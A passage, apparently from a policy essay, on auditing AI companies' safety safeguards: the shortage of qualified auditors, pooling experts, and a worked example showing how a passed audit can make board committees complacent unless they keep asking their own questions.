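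The shortage of skilled people is harder to solve. Many of the best specialists work for developers, and rules that make them wait before becoming auditors will shrink the supply further. Several firms can pool their experts for one audit, and auditors can delegate some of the reading to AI, though this has the problems that METR found. For the next few years, specialists should probably examine the few safeguards against catastrophe while ordinary auditors check approvals, access logs and incident records. If nobody is qualified to judge a safeguard, the auditor should say so in the report rather than pass it.

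The most serious objection is that a passed audit may lead directors to relax. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 safeguards are unsound. If the committee's own questions would expose half of those, 10 would remain in use without any audit. If the committee hires the lenient auditor and stops asking questions, 16 remain, so the company is worse off than with no audit. With the strict auditor, 4 remain if the committee stops asking questions, and only 2 remain if it keeps asking and still exposes half of those the auditor missed.

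A committee can guard against this by writing down its questions about a release before opening the auditor's report. It should then ask all of them, including those the report seems to answer.
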